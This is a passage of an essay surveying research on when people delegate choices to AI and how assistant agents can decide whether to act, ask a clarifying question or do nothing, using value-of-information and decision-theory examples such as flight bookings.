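People also seem to value control over AI systems. In a negotiation experiment, *Choose Your Agent* (2026) found that 44% of participants preferred an AI advisor and only 19% preferred an AI delegate, although the delegate produced the largest gains. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) often wanted AI to do much of a task while they stayed involved or kept the final say. Sometimes a little control is enough for people to accept an algorithm. *Don't patronize me!*, a paper on people's wish to make their own decisions, cites an experiment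 in which people were unwilling to use an algorithm that predicted far better than they did unless they could slightly adjust its results.

Other experiments show people giving decisions away. Sunstein cites *Shifting the Blame* (2012), in which Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let one participant choose a fair or unfair split of some money, or delegate the choice to someone else. When the delegate chose an unfair split, the people who lost out mainly punished the delegate rather than the person who had delegated. Sunstein also cites work by Nadja Dwenger and colleagues on people who would rather flip a coin than decide, even though this typically makes a worse outcome more likely.

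These results are compatible. Participants in the experiments on control were mostly deciding about their own earnings and had little reason to fear blame, whereas those in *Shifting the Blame* were deciding whether other people would lose out. Someone might enjoy picking their own holiday flights but be glad to let an assistant decide which of two friends gets a spare concert ticket.

### Choice engines

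Sunstein has since argued that AI could make choosing much easier. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2025) describes "choice engines", AI systems that help consumers overcome behavioural biases and a lack of information. These problems can lead people to harm their future selves, and he calls such harms internalities. For example, someone might buy a cheap car without considering how much they will spend on fuel. A choice engine could include the cost of fuel in its comparison and recommend a different car. It could also take account of harm to other people, such as pollution. Because consumers care about different things, he wants them to remain largely free to choose something else.

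Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, connects this proposal to Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who defended freedom of choice partly on the grounds that individuals know things that others don't. He argues that personalised choice engines can respect that freedom while making up for what individuals don't know. He acknowledges that self-interested or badly informed people could use such engines to manipulate consumers or exploit their biases, and says legal safeguards are necessary. But in his 2025 article, he allows that an engine might *require* consumers to take account of harm to others, a requirement that may be justified but goes beyond helping them choose.

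### The objection from lost practice

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay by Brendan McCord, replies to *Liberal AI*. McCord thinks choice engines are dangerous because they would work. Mill valued choosing partly because it exercises people's perception and judgment, which he compared to muscles. Someone who accepts an engine's advice on which car to buy may get a better car, but she hasn't had to weigh the options or work out what matters to her. Doing this once hardly matters, but if she does it for every significant choice over a decade, McCord argues, she will lose the judgment she needs to reject the engine's advice sensibly, even though she will still be free to reject it.

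He expects this process to reinforce itself. The more the engine outperforms her, the more rational it is for her to defer to it, so she practises less and falls further behind. She would also be less able to notice if an engine began to exploit her.

McCord also distinguishes agency, the ability to get what one wants, from autonomy, which includes deciding what to want. An engine that corrects biases needs a standard for what counts as a bias. For example, it might treat eating at ten in the evening as a failure of self-control when the user considers it one of the pleasures of the day. If she gradually adopts that standard, she will feel that the engine understands her better and better. This problem would remain even if her ability to choose never declined.

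Sunstein anticipated part of the objection in a 2014 essay. He argued that if people favour active choosing because it makes others more independent and self-sufficient, their reason is paternalistic, and he noted that Mill himself argued this way. This doesn't refute McCord, who doesn't propose forcing anyone to choose. But anyone who wanted to withhold choice engines from willing users for the sake of their character would have to defend paternalism.

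A better reply is that nobody can practise every kind of choice. Sunstein argues that people may exercise their autonomy by concentrating on what matters most to them, and someone who never thinks about router settings has more time to think about where to live. Doerfler adds that choosing for oneself often teaches people very little. A tired person with thousands of films to choose from may just watch another Bond movie. A service that included some unfamiliar films, such as "two percent contemporary Scandinavian," might broaden their tastes more. This reply is convincing for small choices, as long as people use the time they save to make important decisions themselves. It is much less convincing for McCord's example of someone who delegates every significant choice.

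Current AI agents don't seem to provide the variety Doerfler hoped for. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) found that letting AI agents choose made people's choices less distinctive and less diverse. Personalised agents did better on distinctiveness but worse on diversity. The losses were larger when agents made recommendations one at a time instead of in a batch, and when personalised agents used only information from the same domain as the choice. So an assistant planning a month of films might do better to choose them together and to consider what the user reads as well as what they watch.

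### Do people lose skills they stop using?

McCord cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice assignments but 17% lower on exams taken without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a larger set of randomised experiments, which tested 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading comprehension. Participants did better while they had an AI assistant, but after losing it they performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never had one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that in a task on fractions, participants who had lost the assistant solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for those who had never had one. The effect on persistence was strongest when people used the AI to get direct answers.

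How people use an assistant's help seems to affect how well they do without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gave participants logic puzzles and varied the penalty for asking a simulated AI for help. When the penalty was smaller, they asked more often, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. But later performance was more closely related to how much people had kept reasoning on their own than to how often they had asked. This is a reason for an assistant to ask users what they care about before recommending a car, rather than simply naming a model.

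All these experiments tested problem-solving, where there is a correct answer, rather than deciding what one wants. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) comes slightly closer because it studied people's judgment of news. Talking to an AI helped participants at the time, but they didn't learn its strategies, and their unaided ability to spot fake content declined. Their ability to recognise real content stayed the same.

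Evidence from professional work is weaker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a study of experienced doctors who had begun using AI routinely in colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the rate at which they detected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the study covered only nineteen doctors, and the patients they saw before and after they began using AI differed in ways that affect detection. Detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

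There is also some evidence that people don't defer completely to AI advice, at least at first. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then randomly received either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation. Although 81% changed their portfolios, only about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into their final choices. However, participants received advice only once, and McCord's argument is about what happens after years of it.

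Testing that argument would require a measure of what people lose over time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes comparing the unaided decisions people make after repeated assistance with those they would have made if they had never been assisted. If the decisions made after assistance are worse, people have lost skill. This works for colonoscopies, where a missed growth is clearly a mistake, but it is harder to say that someone has chosen the wrong car, because the right one depends on what they want. Researchers could instead ask people who had used a choice engine for several years what matters to them in a car, then test whether they notice when a recommendation ignores it.

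## The cost of working out how to decide

Someone who buys a car through a choice engine avoids comparing dozens of models, but they first have to decide whether to use the engine. That decision takes time, and so would deciding how much time to give it. This regress of deciding how to decide arises whenever thinking takes time or effort, so it also affects an AI agent working out whether to act, ask or return the decision to the user.

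In *Why Bounded Rationality?*, a survey for economists, Conlisk (1996) puts the regress in symbols. *P* is the original problem, such as which flight to book, ignoring the effort of thinking. *F* is the operation of adding that effort to a problem, so *F*(*P*) is the problem of how much effort to spend on choosing a flight. But solving *F*(*P*) also takes effort, which creates a further problem, *F*²(*P*), and so on without end.

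According to standard decision theory, people should take the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This seems to imply that nobody should ever calculate which option is best. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who can go left, go right, or calculate which is better and then do that. Suppose left is worth 10, right is worth 8, and calculating reduces the value by 1. Calculating leads to going left and is worth 9, so it would be better to go left straight away. But that doesn't help a person who doesn't yet know that left is better.

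In practice, everyone stops deciding how to decide at some point. Lin (2014), in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, takes the problem to be explaining what makes it rational to stop. Smith (1991), in *Deciding How to Decide*, asks whether there is a regress problem at all. Smith's paper was one of only three Conlisk found that discussed the regress in any detail.

### Stopping when an option is good enough

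The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted to replace the perfectly rational "economic man" with behaviour suited to the information and computing capacity people actually have. One such behaviour is satisficing, which means looking at options one at a time and taking the first that is good enough. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of someone who wants a hotel room for under $150, within five miles of a conference, with at least three stars and a continental breakfast. They book the first room that qualifies, without estimating what they might find by searching longer.

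This person might reject an excellent $100 hotel because it is six miles away, then book a barely adequate one for $149. Simon would still have called the booking rational if satisficing was a sensible way to choose, because he held that behaviour is procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation."

The philosopher Jon Elster argued that satisficing also ends the regress, since at some level a person can stop deliberating and do something satisfactory. Thorstad disagrees, because a satisficer needs a price limit, an order in which to look at hotels and a way of lowering their standards if nothing qualifies, and they could deliberate about each of these. That is true, but most people take the price limit from their last trip or their employer's expenses policy. Satisficing ends the regress only for someone who already has a starting point they don't question.

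Conlisk reaches a similar conclusion, quoting the economist Leif Johansen: "At some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds." For practical purposes, Conlisk recommends considering *P* and *F*(*P*) and ignoring everything above them. His example of *F*(*P*) has a person who can use a free rule of thumb or spend effort *T* getting closer to the perfect decision. If *X*(*T*) is the decision they reach, Π is its payoff and each unit of effort costs *C*, they should choose *T* to maximise

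*E*{Π[*X*(*T*)]} − *CT*

where *E* stands for the average over the unpredictable results of thinking. At the best *T*, a little more thought would add exactly as much to the expected payoff as it costs. If thinking is free, the person thinks until they find the perfect decision, and if it is very expensive they use the rule of thumb. Between these extremes they make what the economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt called an "optimally imperfect decision."

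Conlisk recognizes that *F*(*P*) is often more complicated than *P*, which makes it unclear why someone who can't solve *P* could solve *F*(*P*). People might learn the right amount of effort from experience, but only if they face a long series of problems for which the best amount stays the same, and only if they settle on that amount. Otherwise, he says, stopping at *F*(*P*) may be only a convenient compromise. An assistant that books a hotel every week comes closer to meeting these conditions than a young person planning their finances for life, who gets no practice.

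### Whether the regress has to stop

Economists sometimes explain imperfect choices by assuming that people use the best decision procedure, given the time and effort that thinking takes. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, worried that this might be inconsistent. If people choose actions imperfectly because choosing is hard, it seems odd to assume that they choose procedures perfectly. But if choosing a procedure is also hard, people must decide how to choose one, and so on. Lipman argues that economists can account for every level of this regress.

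In Lipman's example, a person can take $100 or a gamble that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. They can see the number, so in one sense they have all the information, but they don't know what it implies. To predict their choice, an economist has to describe what they believe about the number and how they could learn more, such as by testing it on a computer. They may not know how long the test would take, so the economist has to add ways of finding that out, such as buying a book of algorithms. They could also look up how common primes of that length are. About one in 1,150 numbers of that length is prime, which favours the gamble unless somebody deliberately chose a prime. Each new option brings new uncertainty, which creates further options for reducing it.

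Lipman proves that this process eventually leaves nothing to add. The model then contains every option the person sees, including every way of thinking further, and all their uncertainty about those options. The only remaining assumption is that they take whichever option looks best to them. They may be badly wrong about which is best, but Lipman argues that only whim could explain their taking an option that looked worse.

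Even infinitely many levels, numbered one, two, three and so on, may not be enough to reach this point. A person could plan to use one calculation from each level in turn, and that plan would not belong to any of those levels. Lipman therefore continues the sequence with transfinite numbers, which mathematicians use to count beyond all the whole numbers.

The person in the model never has to work through these levels, because the economist does it for them. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't help a traveller decide whether to look at one more hotel. Lipman's proof shows that a suitable model exists without showing how to build it, and it takes the person's beliefs about their options as given.

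Thorstad judges each level separately. Booking a hotel is rational if no other booking would have been better, while satisficing is rational if no other way of choosing would have been better once the effort of choosing is included. A person can therefore choose in a rational way and still make an irrational booking. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational." Thorstad thinks this paradox comes from treating the two judgments as one. He also sees no need to solve every level at once. People probably face only the first few, and the right amount of twelfth-order deliberation is none, because it would take too much effort and be too unreliable.

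Thorstad gives the example of a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked the price of the ball, many intelligent people say ten cents, though the answer is five. Thorstad argues that they may still be monitoring their own thinking quite well, since checking every quick answer would take too much effort and some mistakes are bound to get through. Similarly, a user whose assistant books the wrong hotel has good reason to complain about the hotel, but one bad booking doesn't show that the assistant should have asked.

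### The value of more thought

Computer scientists have a more practical test for when to stop thinking. *Learning to select computations* (2017) attributes it to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who defined the value of a computation as the improvement it should bring to the final decision, minus its cost. A computation here is any step of reasoning. If an agent could take only one more step, *c*, before acting, the value of that step would be

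VOC(*c*) = *E*[*V* after *c*] − *V* now − cost of *c*

where *V* is the expected value of whichever action looks best at the time, and *E* averages over the possible results of the step. The agent should keep thinking while some step has a positive value, and act when none does.

Suppose an agent has found a direct flight for £140. Spending another minute on combinations of trains and flights has a one-in-ten chance of finding an equally good trip for £120, so the expected gain is £2. If the delay costs 50p on average, because the fare may rise, the extra minute is worth £1.50 and the agent should continue. If the following minute has only a one-in-fifty chance of saving £20, the expected gain is 40p, which is less than the cost of the delay, so the agent should book. A step that can't change the agent's choice has no expected gain, even if the agent learns something from it.

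The full definition is harder to apply because it assumes that the agent will continue in the best possible way after each step. The value of one step then depends on the value of all the steps that might follow, and working this out is usually harder than solving the original problem. Practical versions therefore treat each step as if it were the last before acting.

*Selecting Computations* (2014) proves that whenever an agent should keep thinking under this one-step rule, it should also keep thinking under the best possible policy. This is because the agent could always take the one worthwhile step and then stop. The rule errs only by stopping the agent too soon. For example, suppose the alternative to the £140 flight is a journey in two legs, each equally likely to cost £60 or £120, and checking a price costs £1. If the agent checks one leg and finds that it costs £60, the expected cost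 of the whole journey is still £150, so the agent would keep the flight. One check can't change the decision, so under the one-step rule the agent books the flight without checking. But there is a one-in-four chance that both legs cost £60, which would save £20. An agent that checked the second leg whenever the first was cheap would gain £5 on average and spend only £1.50 on checking.

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, showed that the one-step assumption is "untenable in general" but used it anyway. Their program for the board game Othello soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions the same way, so the advantage came from choosing better which positions to examine.

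Calculating the value of a computation is itself a computation, so the formula does not remove the regress. Russell and Wefald dealt with this by using a calculation that takes little compute. Designers can also work out a policy once, beforehand, for an agent to follow thousands of times. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) describes policies that specify which computation to perform next, given what the agent currently believes, and treats them as decision strategies that a person could use.

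### When a rule pays for itself

Writing a rule for an assistant is another way to do the thinking beforehand. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit say this may be worthwhile if it takes far less work than deciding all the cases individually as they arise.

Suppose a user spends half a minute approving each of an assistant's small purchases. Writing a rule to replace these approvals would take 10 minutes, and the rule would sometimes allow a purchase the user would have refused. If the harm from these errors is equivalent to losing 0.1 minutes per purchase, the rule saves a net 0.4 minutes each time and makes up for the time spent writing it after 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25 purchases. After 100 purchases, individual approvals would have taken 50 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for the rule, including the harm from errors. If the assistant drafts the rule and the user needs only two minutes to check it, the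 rule makes up for that time after five purchases.

The average of 0.1 minutes could come from frequent small errors or rare large ones. A wrong purchase might take five minutes to return or cause a loss equivalent to 500 minutes.

| Errors under the rule | Average cost per purchase | When the rule pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50, costing 5 minutes each | 0.1 minutes | After 25 purchases |
| 1 in 5,000, costing 500 minutes each | 0.1 minutes | After 25 purchases, on average |
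| 1 in 2,000, costing 500 minutes each | 0.25 minutes | After 40 purchases |
| 1 in 1,000, costing 500 minutes each | 0.5 minutes | Never |

When errors are rare and large, whether to let the assistant buy without approval depends on a probability that the user can hardly estimate. If one purchase in 5,000 goes badly wrong, there is a 98% chance that the first 100 will go well. If it is one in 1,000, the chance is still about 90%. The user therefore learns very little from a hundred trouble-free purchases about whether the rule is worthwhile. Even if it is worthwhile on average, a user who couldn't afford the large loss may sensibly prefer to keep approving purchases.

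Adding an exception usually makes more sense than giving up the rule. Suppose the user spends another five minutes listing the kinds of purchase that could go badly wrong, and the assistant asks only about those, which are 2% of the total. If this prevents all the errors, the rule takes 0.01 minutes per purchase on average, and after 31 purchases it has saved more time than it took to set up. The comparison also assumes that users never approve a bad purchase themselves. If they sometimes do, the rule looks better.

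Users often don't know how many purchases they will make. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a skier who must choose between renting and buying skis without knowing how often they will ski. In this example, the user could approve the first 25 purchases and then write the rule. That would always take less than twice the effort of the better method, without the user having to predict how many purchases they would make.

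### Why assistants need settled defaults

An assistant could try to avoid working out how to decide by asking, "Do you want to pick, or shall I?", but Sunstein points out that this question is itself a burden. Suppose answering it takes 0.2 minutes, the assistant handles 200 small matters a month, and the user would want to decide ten of them. Asking every time would take 40 minutes a month to find those ten. That would be worthwhile only if settling the ten without the user did harm equivalent to more than four minutes each, on average. For choices such as which brand of printer paper to buy, the harm would almost certainly be smaller.

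An assistant that asks whether the user wants to be asked still has to decide when to ask that, so for most matters somebody has to set a default in advance. The default can include asking. Either "book everything" or "book trains, but ask before booking flights" would save the assistant from raising the question of who decides each time. The user can change the default if it works badly, and reviewing it every few months would take much less time than discussing it with every purchase.

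A default is less useful for large, unusual decisions. Someone who asks for help moving to another city may never have told the assistant which parts of the move they want to handle themselves. Asking is worth the few seconds it takes, because the user may live with the outcome for years.

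## Working out whether a question is worth asking

When no default covers a matter, an agent has to judge whether a question is worth the user's time. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) shows how to calculate this for LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to use their calendar. It based the estimate on the message's wording, using a classifier initially trained on about 1,000 emails. It then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or went ahead and drafted an appointment for them to check.

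### When to act, ask or do nothing

LookOut could act or not act, and the user could want an appointment or not, so there were four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how good it is for the user. He then adds two utilities for asking, one for when the user wants an appointment and one for when they don't. The numbers below are only an illustration.

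| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | 1 | 0 |
| **Do nothing** | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| **Ask** | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Leave asking aside for now, and let *p* be the probability that the user wants an appointment. If they do, acting is better than doing nothing by a benefit *B*, here 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If they don't, acting is worse by a harm *H*, here 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. Acting is therefore better on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means when *p* is above

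*H* / (*H* + *B*)

With these numbers the threshold is 0.9 / 1.5, or 60%. If an unwanted appointment did less harm, the threshold would be lower.

Asking replaces this threshold with two others. It is worth 0.8 whatever the user wants, which is more than doing nothing when *p* is above 20% and more than acting when *p* is below 80%. So LookOut should do nothing below 20%, ask between 20% and 80%, and act above 80%. If a question were worth only 0.5 because the user was giving a presentation, LookOut should never ask, since acting and doing nothing are each worth 0.6 even at 60%.

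The thresholds also depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more if the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold. LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Someone who sets the upper threshold at 80% is implicitly treating an unwanted appointment as four times as bad as a needless question.

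LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user continue from there.

### What an answer is worth

Horvitz's method assigns a value to asking but doesn't derive it from what the answer might change. This is a problem when an agent could ask several questions. An agent booking a flight, for example, could ask about the airport, the fare or the luggage, and needs to know which answer would improve the booking most.

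Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply an older idea from decision theory to this problem. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966. Let *V* be the expected value of whichever action looks best, given what the agent currently believes about the user. The value of a question *q* is

VoI(*q*) = *E*[*V* after the answer to *q*] − *V* now

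where *E* averages over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. If each question costs *c*, the agent should ask the one with the highest VoI(*q*) − *c*, provided that this is above zero, and otherwise act. The formula has the same form as the value of a computation in the previous section, with the user's answer taking the place of a step of reasoning.

Suppose an agent booking a flight to London is 80% sure that the user wants Heathrow. A correct booking is worth 10. A wrong one is worth −20 if the ticket is non-refundable and 8 if it is refundable, since the user can then change it with little trouble. Asking first subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome.

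| | Non-refundable | Refundable |
|---|---|---|
| Book Heathrow now | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6 |
| Book after the answer | 10 | 10 |
| Value of the question | 6 | 0.4 |
| Value minus cost | 5 | −0.6 |

The agent should ask about the airport before booking the non-refundable ticket, but should book the refundable one without asking about the airport. It may still need to ask permission to spend the money.

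A fixed confidence threshold treats the two tickets alike. An agent that asks whenever it is less than 90% sure will ask about both, and one that asks only below 70% will ask about neither. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1970 result by C. K. Chow that shows when a threshold works. If a system can decline to answer, and declining is a fraction λ as bad as an error, it should answer when its probability of being right is at least 1 − λ. With the non-refundable ticket, a mistake is 30 times as bad as a question, so the agent should book without asking only if it is at least 97% sure. With the refundable ticket, a mistake is twice as bad as a question, and the threshold falls to 50%. If Heathrow and Gatwick are the only possibilities, one of them always has a probability of at least 50%, so asking about the refundable ticket is never better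 than booking the more likely airport.

The example assumes that the user knows the answer. If there is an even chance that they don't yet know where their meeting will be, the question about the non-refundable ticket is worth 3 instead of 6.

It also assumes that the user will notice a mistake in time to change a refundable ticket. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that compares the benefit of asking first with the benefit of acting and letting the user correct the result. If the user would overlook the wrong airport half the time, and would then be as badly off as with a non-refundable ticket, a wrong refundable booking is worth −6 on average instead of 8. The question is then worth 3.2, so the agent should ask. It should ask whenever the chance of the user overlooking the mistake is more than about 11%. A refundable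 fare therefore justifies not asking only if the agent clearly reports what it has booked.

### How an agent makes the calculation

Dong and colleagues use a language model to supply the numbers. At each turn, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It considers a small set of questions with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers.
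3. For each question, it predicts how a user with each of the possible wishes would reply. This gives the probability of each answer.
4. It adds each imagined answer to the conversation, estimates the probabilities again, and finds the value of the best action.
5. It averages these values, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question.
6. If the best question is still worth more than zero, it asks it and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it acts. It also acts once it reaches a limit on the number of questions.

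The agent looks only one question ahead, so it can stop asking too soon when changing the booking would take two answers together. The one-step rule for computations has the same problem.

The researchers tested the method on four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both released in 2025. In a game of Twenty Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct answer earned one point. In a medical version based on real conversations between doctors and patients, it had to choose among 15 diseases, and a correct answer earned ten points. In a flight task, it saw five earlier choices by a user and predicted which of three new flights the user would prefer. In a shopping task, the researchers removed details such as size and colour from the request.

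The paper compares the method with four others: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model judge whether it was confident enough, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. It reports that the method, without any tuning, matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14 on the two guessing games combined, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold.

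The detailed results are more mixed. In the same setting, asking 20 questions about every animal and ten about every patient scored 14.40. That worked because the penalty per question was so small. When the penalty was 0.05, the same plan scored 6.00 and the best fixed plan scored 8.30, while the new method scored 9.07. But with Gemini, the method fell behind at higher penalties. At 0.10 it scored 1.38, against 2.28 for a confidence threshold. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, so the agent would have done better to ask nothing, which suggests that it overestimated the value of the answers.

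On the flight task, GPT-4.1 did as well with about 1.5 questions per user as when it always asked four. One pair of games shows that a confidence threshold can stop an agent too early or too late. With a 90% threshold, the agent stopped after asking a patient nine questions and gave the wrong diagnosis, while the agent that calculated the value of its questions asked thirteen and got it right. In the animal game, both agents correctly guessed an alpaca, but the agent with the threshold asked 17 questions, while the other stopped after eight, when it was only 55% sure.

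These tests used simulated users, and the researchers assigned the utilities. With a penalty of 0.01 points per question, a correct diagnosis worth ten points would justify up to 1,000 questions, and few patients would answer that many. The agent also chose from questions and actions defined in advance. The results therefore show that an agent can weigh penalties it has been given, but they don't show whether those penalties reflect how real people feel when an assistant interrupts them.

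### Costs that differ between questions and people

Dong and colleagues give every question the same penalty, which they acknowledge is a simplification. "Heathrow or Gatwick?" takes a second to read, while a paragraph about fare classes takes longer. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) counts each question, then adds one penalty for the effort of reading it and another if its answer is unlikely to be useful. A language model scores both, and the researchers checked its scores against human judgment. The burden of a question also depends on how many other agents are asking the same person for attention, which the next section discusses.

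None of these costs includes how much the user values making the decision. As an illustration, which doesn't come from Dong and colleagues, the agent could add a term *d* and ask when

VoI(*q*) − *c* + *d* > 0

Here *d* is positive for someone who likes to choose and negative for someone who would rather not. A user who enjoys planning trips might have a *d* of 2. Asking about the refundable ticket then comes to 0.4 − 1 + 2 = 1.4, so the agent should ask even though the answer will hardly improve the booking. Someone who hates such choices might have a *d* of −3. The agent should still ask them about the non-refundable ticket, since 6 − 1 − 3 = 2, but not about the refundable one.

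An agent would find *d* hard to estimate because it varies between decisions as well as between people. The same user may care about holiday flights but not business trips. If *c* already includes the user's dislike of choosing, *d* should leave it out so that it isn't counted twice. The agent needs *d* only when the user hasn't said whether they want to choose. If they have, the agent should do as they said.

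### Do people ask this way?

In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's questions follow a similar calculation. Their calculation uses expected regret, which is how much worse a person can expect to do by acting now than by acting with full information. In the flight example, booking Heathrow has a 0.2 chance of being wrong and a regret of 30 if it is, so the expected regret is 0.2 × 30 = 6. This equals the value of the question because the answer would remove all doubt.

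In one experiment, 125 people read scenarios such as a customer asking a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" The bar had four or eight drinks, half of them cocktails and half soft drinks. The customer was either equally likely to want each kind or almost certain to want one kind in particular. Participants could list everything, list one kind, or ask what the customer was looking for.

With eight drinks, participants asked more often when the customer's preference was unclear. With four, uncertainty had no clear effect on asking, and participants tended to handle it by listing every drink. Expected regret can explain this. On a scale where the ideal short answer is worth 1, the researchers estimated that listing all eight drinks reduced the answer's value by 0.32 and listing all four reduced it by 0.11. Using their average estimates, expected regret with eight drinks is about 0.32 if the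 preference is unclear and 0.17 if it is fairly clear. With four drinks it is about 0.11 either way, because the bartender can always name them all. A model based on expected regret also fitted the answers better than versions that ignored either the uncertainty or the penalty for a long answer.

In a further experiment, 120 people read instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. In other scenarios a mistake was much more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated how likely they would be to act and to ask. Their rating for asking was about 20 points out of 100 higher with some uncertainty than with none. Greater uncertainty raised it no further, although their willingness to act kept falling. Serious consequences also made people more likely to ask, but had a smaller effect than uncertainty.

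This fits expected regret less well. Someone who opens a cabinet at random will be wrong half the time with two cabinets and two-thirds of the time with three. Expected regret therefore rises by a third, but people were no more inclined to ask. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that people first use something like a threshold to decide whether they know enough to act, and then compare the possible actions. They didn't fit their model to this experiment because they saw "no obvious common currency" for comparing a long-winded answer with a broken door.

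People seem to weigh uncertainty against the possible downsides, but only roughly. The experiments also didn't vary how disruptive it was to ask. A friend standing in the kitchen can answer at once, so it may be reasonable to ask them about any doubt. An assistant that did the same would interrupt people at work far too often.

### Unclear requests and unsure models

An agent may hesitate because the request is unclear or because the task is hard. The user can tell it whether "London" means Heathrow, but it should read the fare conditions to find out whether a fare allows changes. Lin and colleagues point out that looking things up can't settle what a user meant, and that asking users for facts they may not know wastes their time.

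A single confidence score mixes up uncertainty about what the user wants with uncertainty about whether the next action will help. Researchers often divide uncertainty into a part that more information could reduce and a part that it couldn't. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) cites an argument that this division doesn't hold for a chatbot, because uncertainty about a request may be impossible to reduce with the information available but easy to reduce by asking. The paper instead has the agent report two numbers at every step. One is request uncertainty, from 0 if the user has specified everything relevant to 1 if critical details are missing. The other is the agent's confidence that its next action will help. If request uncertainty is 0.5 or higher, the agent has to ask.

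Matsnev tested this on simulated shopping and household tasks, making half of the requests vague, such as "Put a mug somewhere." He ran five models with his method, then compared them with the same models reporting a single confidence score. He measured how well they chose when to ask with an F1 score, which is high only if a model catches most of the vague requests and seldom asks about clear ones. Averaged over the models, separating the two kinds of uncertainty raised the score by 73% on the household tasks. It also helped all five models on the shopping tasks.

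The results still varied widely between models. On the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 caught 83% of the vague requests and GPT-5.1 only about 11%. No single threshold suited every model. When it was raised to 0.75 on the household tasks, DeepSeek caught 98% of vague requests and GPT-5.1 fewer than 4%. Average task success was also slightly lower with the new method, at 27.0% compared with 28.6% for a single confidence score, across all the models and benchmarks, including some without deliberately vague requests. Matsnev found that agents sometimes spent so much of their reasoning on whether a request was clear that they gave little thought to the action itself.

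By separating the two kinds of uncertainty, an agent can tell whether the user is the right person to ask, but not whether the question is worth asking. The request for a flight to London is equally vague whether or not the ticket is refundable, but a wrong guess is harder to undo if it isn't. An agent could use Matsnev's distinction to decide which gaps the user could fill, then calculate which of those are worth asking about.

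### When the numbers are guesses

One objection to all these calculations is that nobody knows the numbers they need. Lin and colleagues observe that classical decision theory generally assumes an explicit model of how the environment behaves, which agents built on language models lack. These agents must estimate the probabilities, and their estimates may be poor. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less accurate for diseases.

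Small errors in the estimates often don't change whether the agent should ask. In the flight example, it should ask about the non-refundable ticket even if it is 95% sure of Heathrow rather than 60%. If a wrong booking were worth −10 instead of −20, the question would still be worth 4. Errors are most likely to change the decision when asking and acting are almost equally good, and then choosing the wrong one does little harm.

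Systematic overconfidence is much more serious. Suppose the agent believes it is 98% sure of Heathrow but is right in only 80% of such cases. It will value the question about the non-refundable ticket at 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 and book without asking, although the question is worth 0.2 × 30 = 6. Errors of this size are plausible. In Matsnev's tests, GPT-5.1's stated confidence was consistently too high, and it differed from the actual success rate by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points, depending on the task and method. Those figures are about completing whole tasks, so they don't show how well a model can guess an airport, but they are a good reason to check an agent's estimates against its record. If it has been right in only 80% of the cases where it claimed 98%, it should use 80%.

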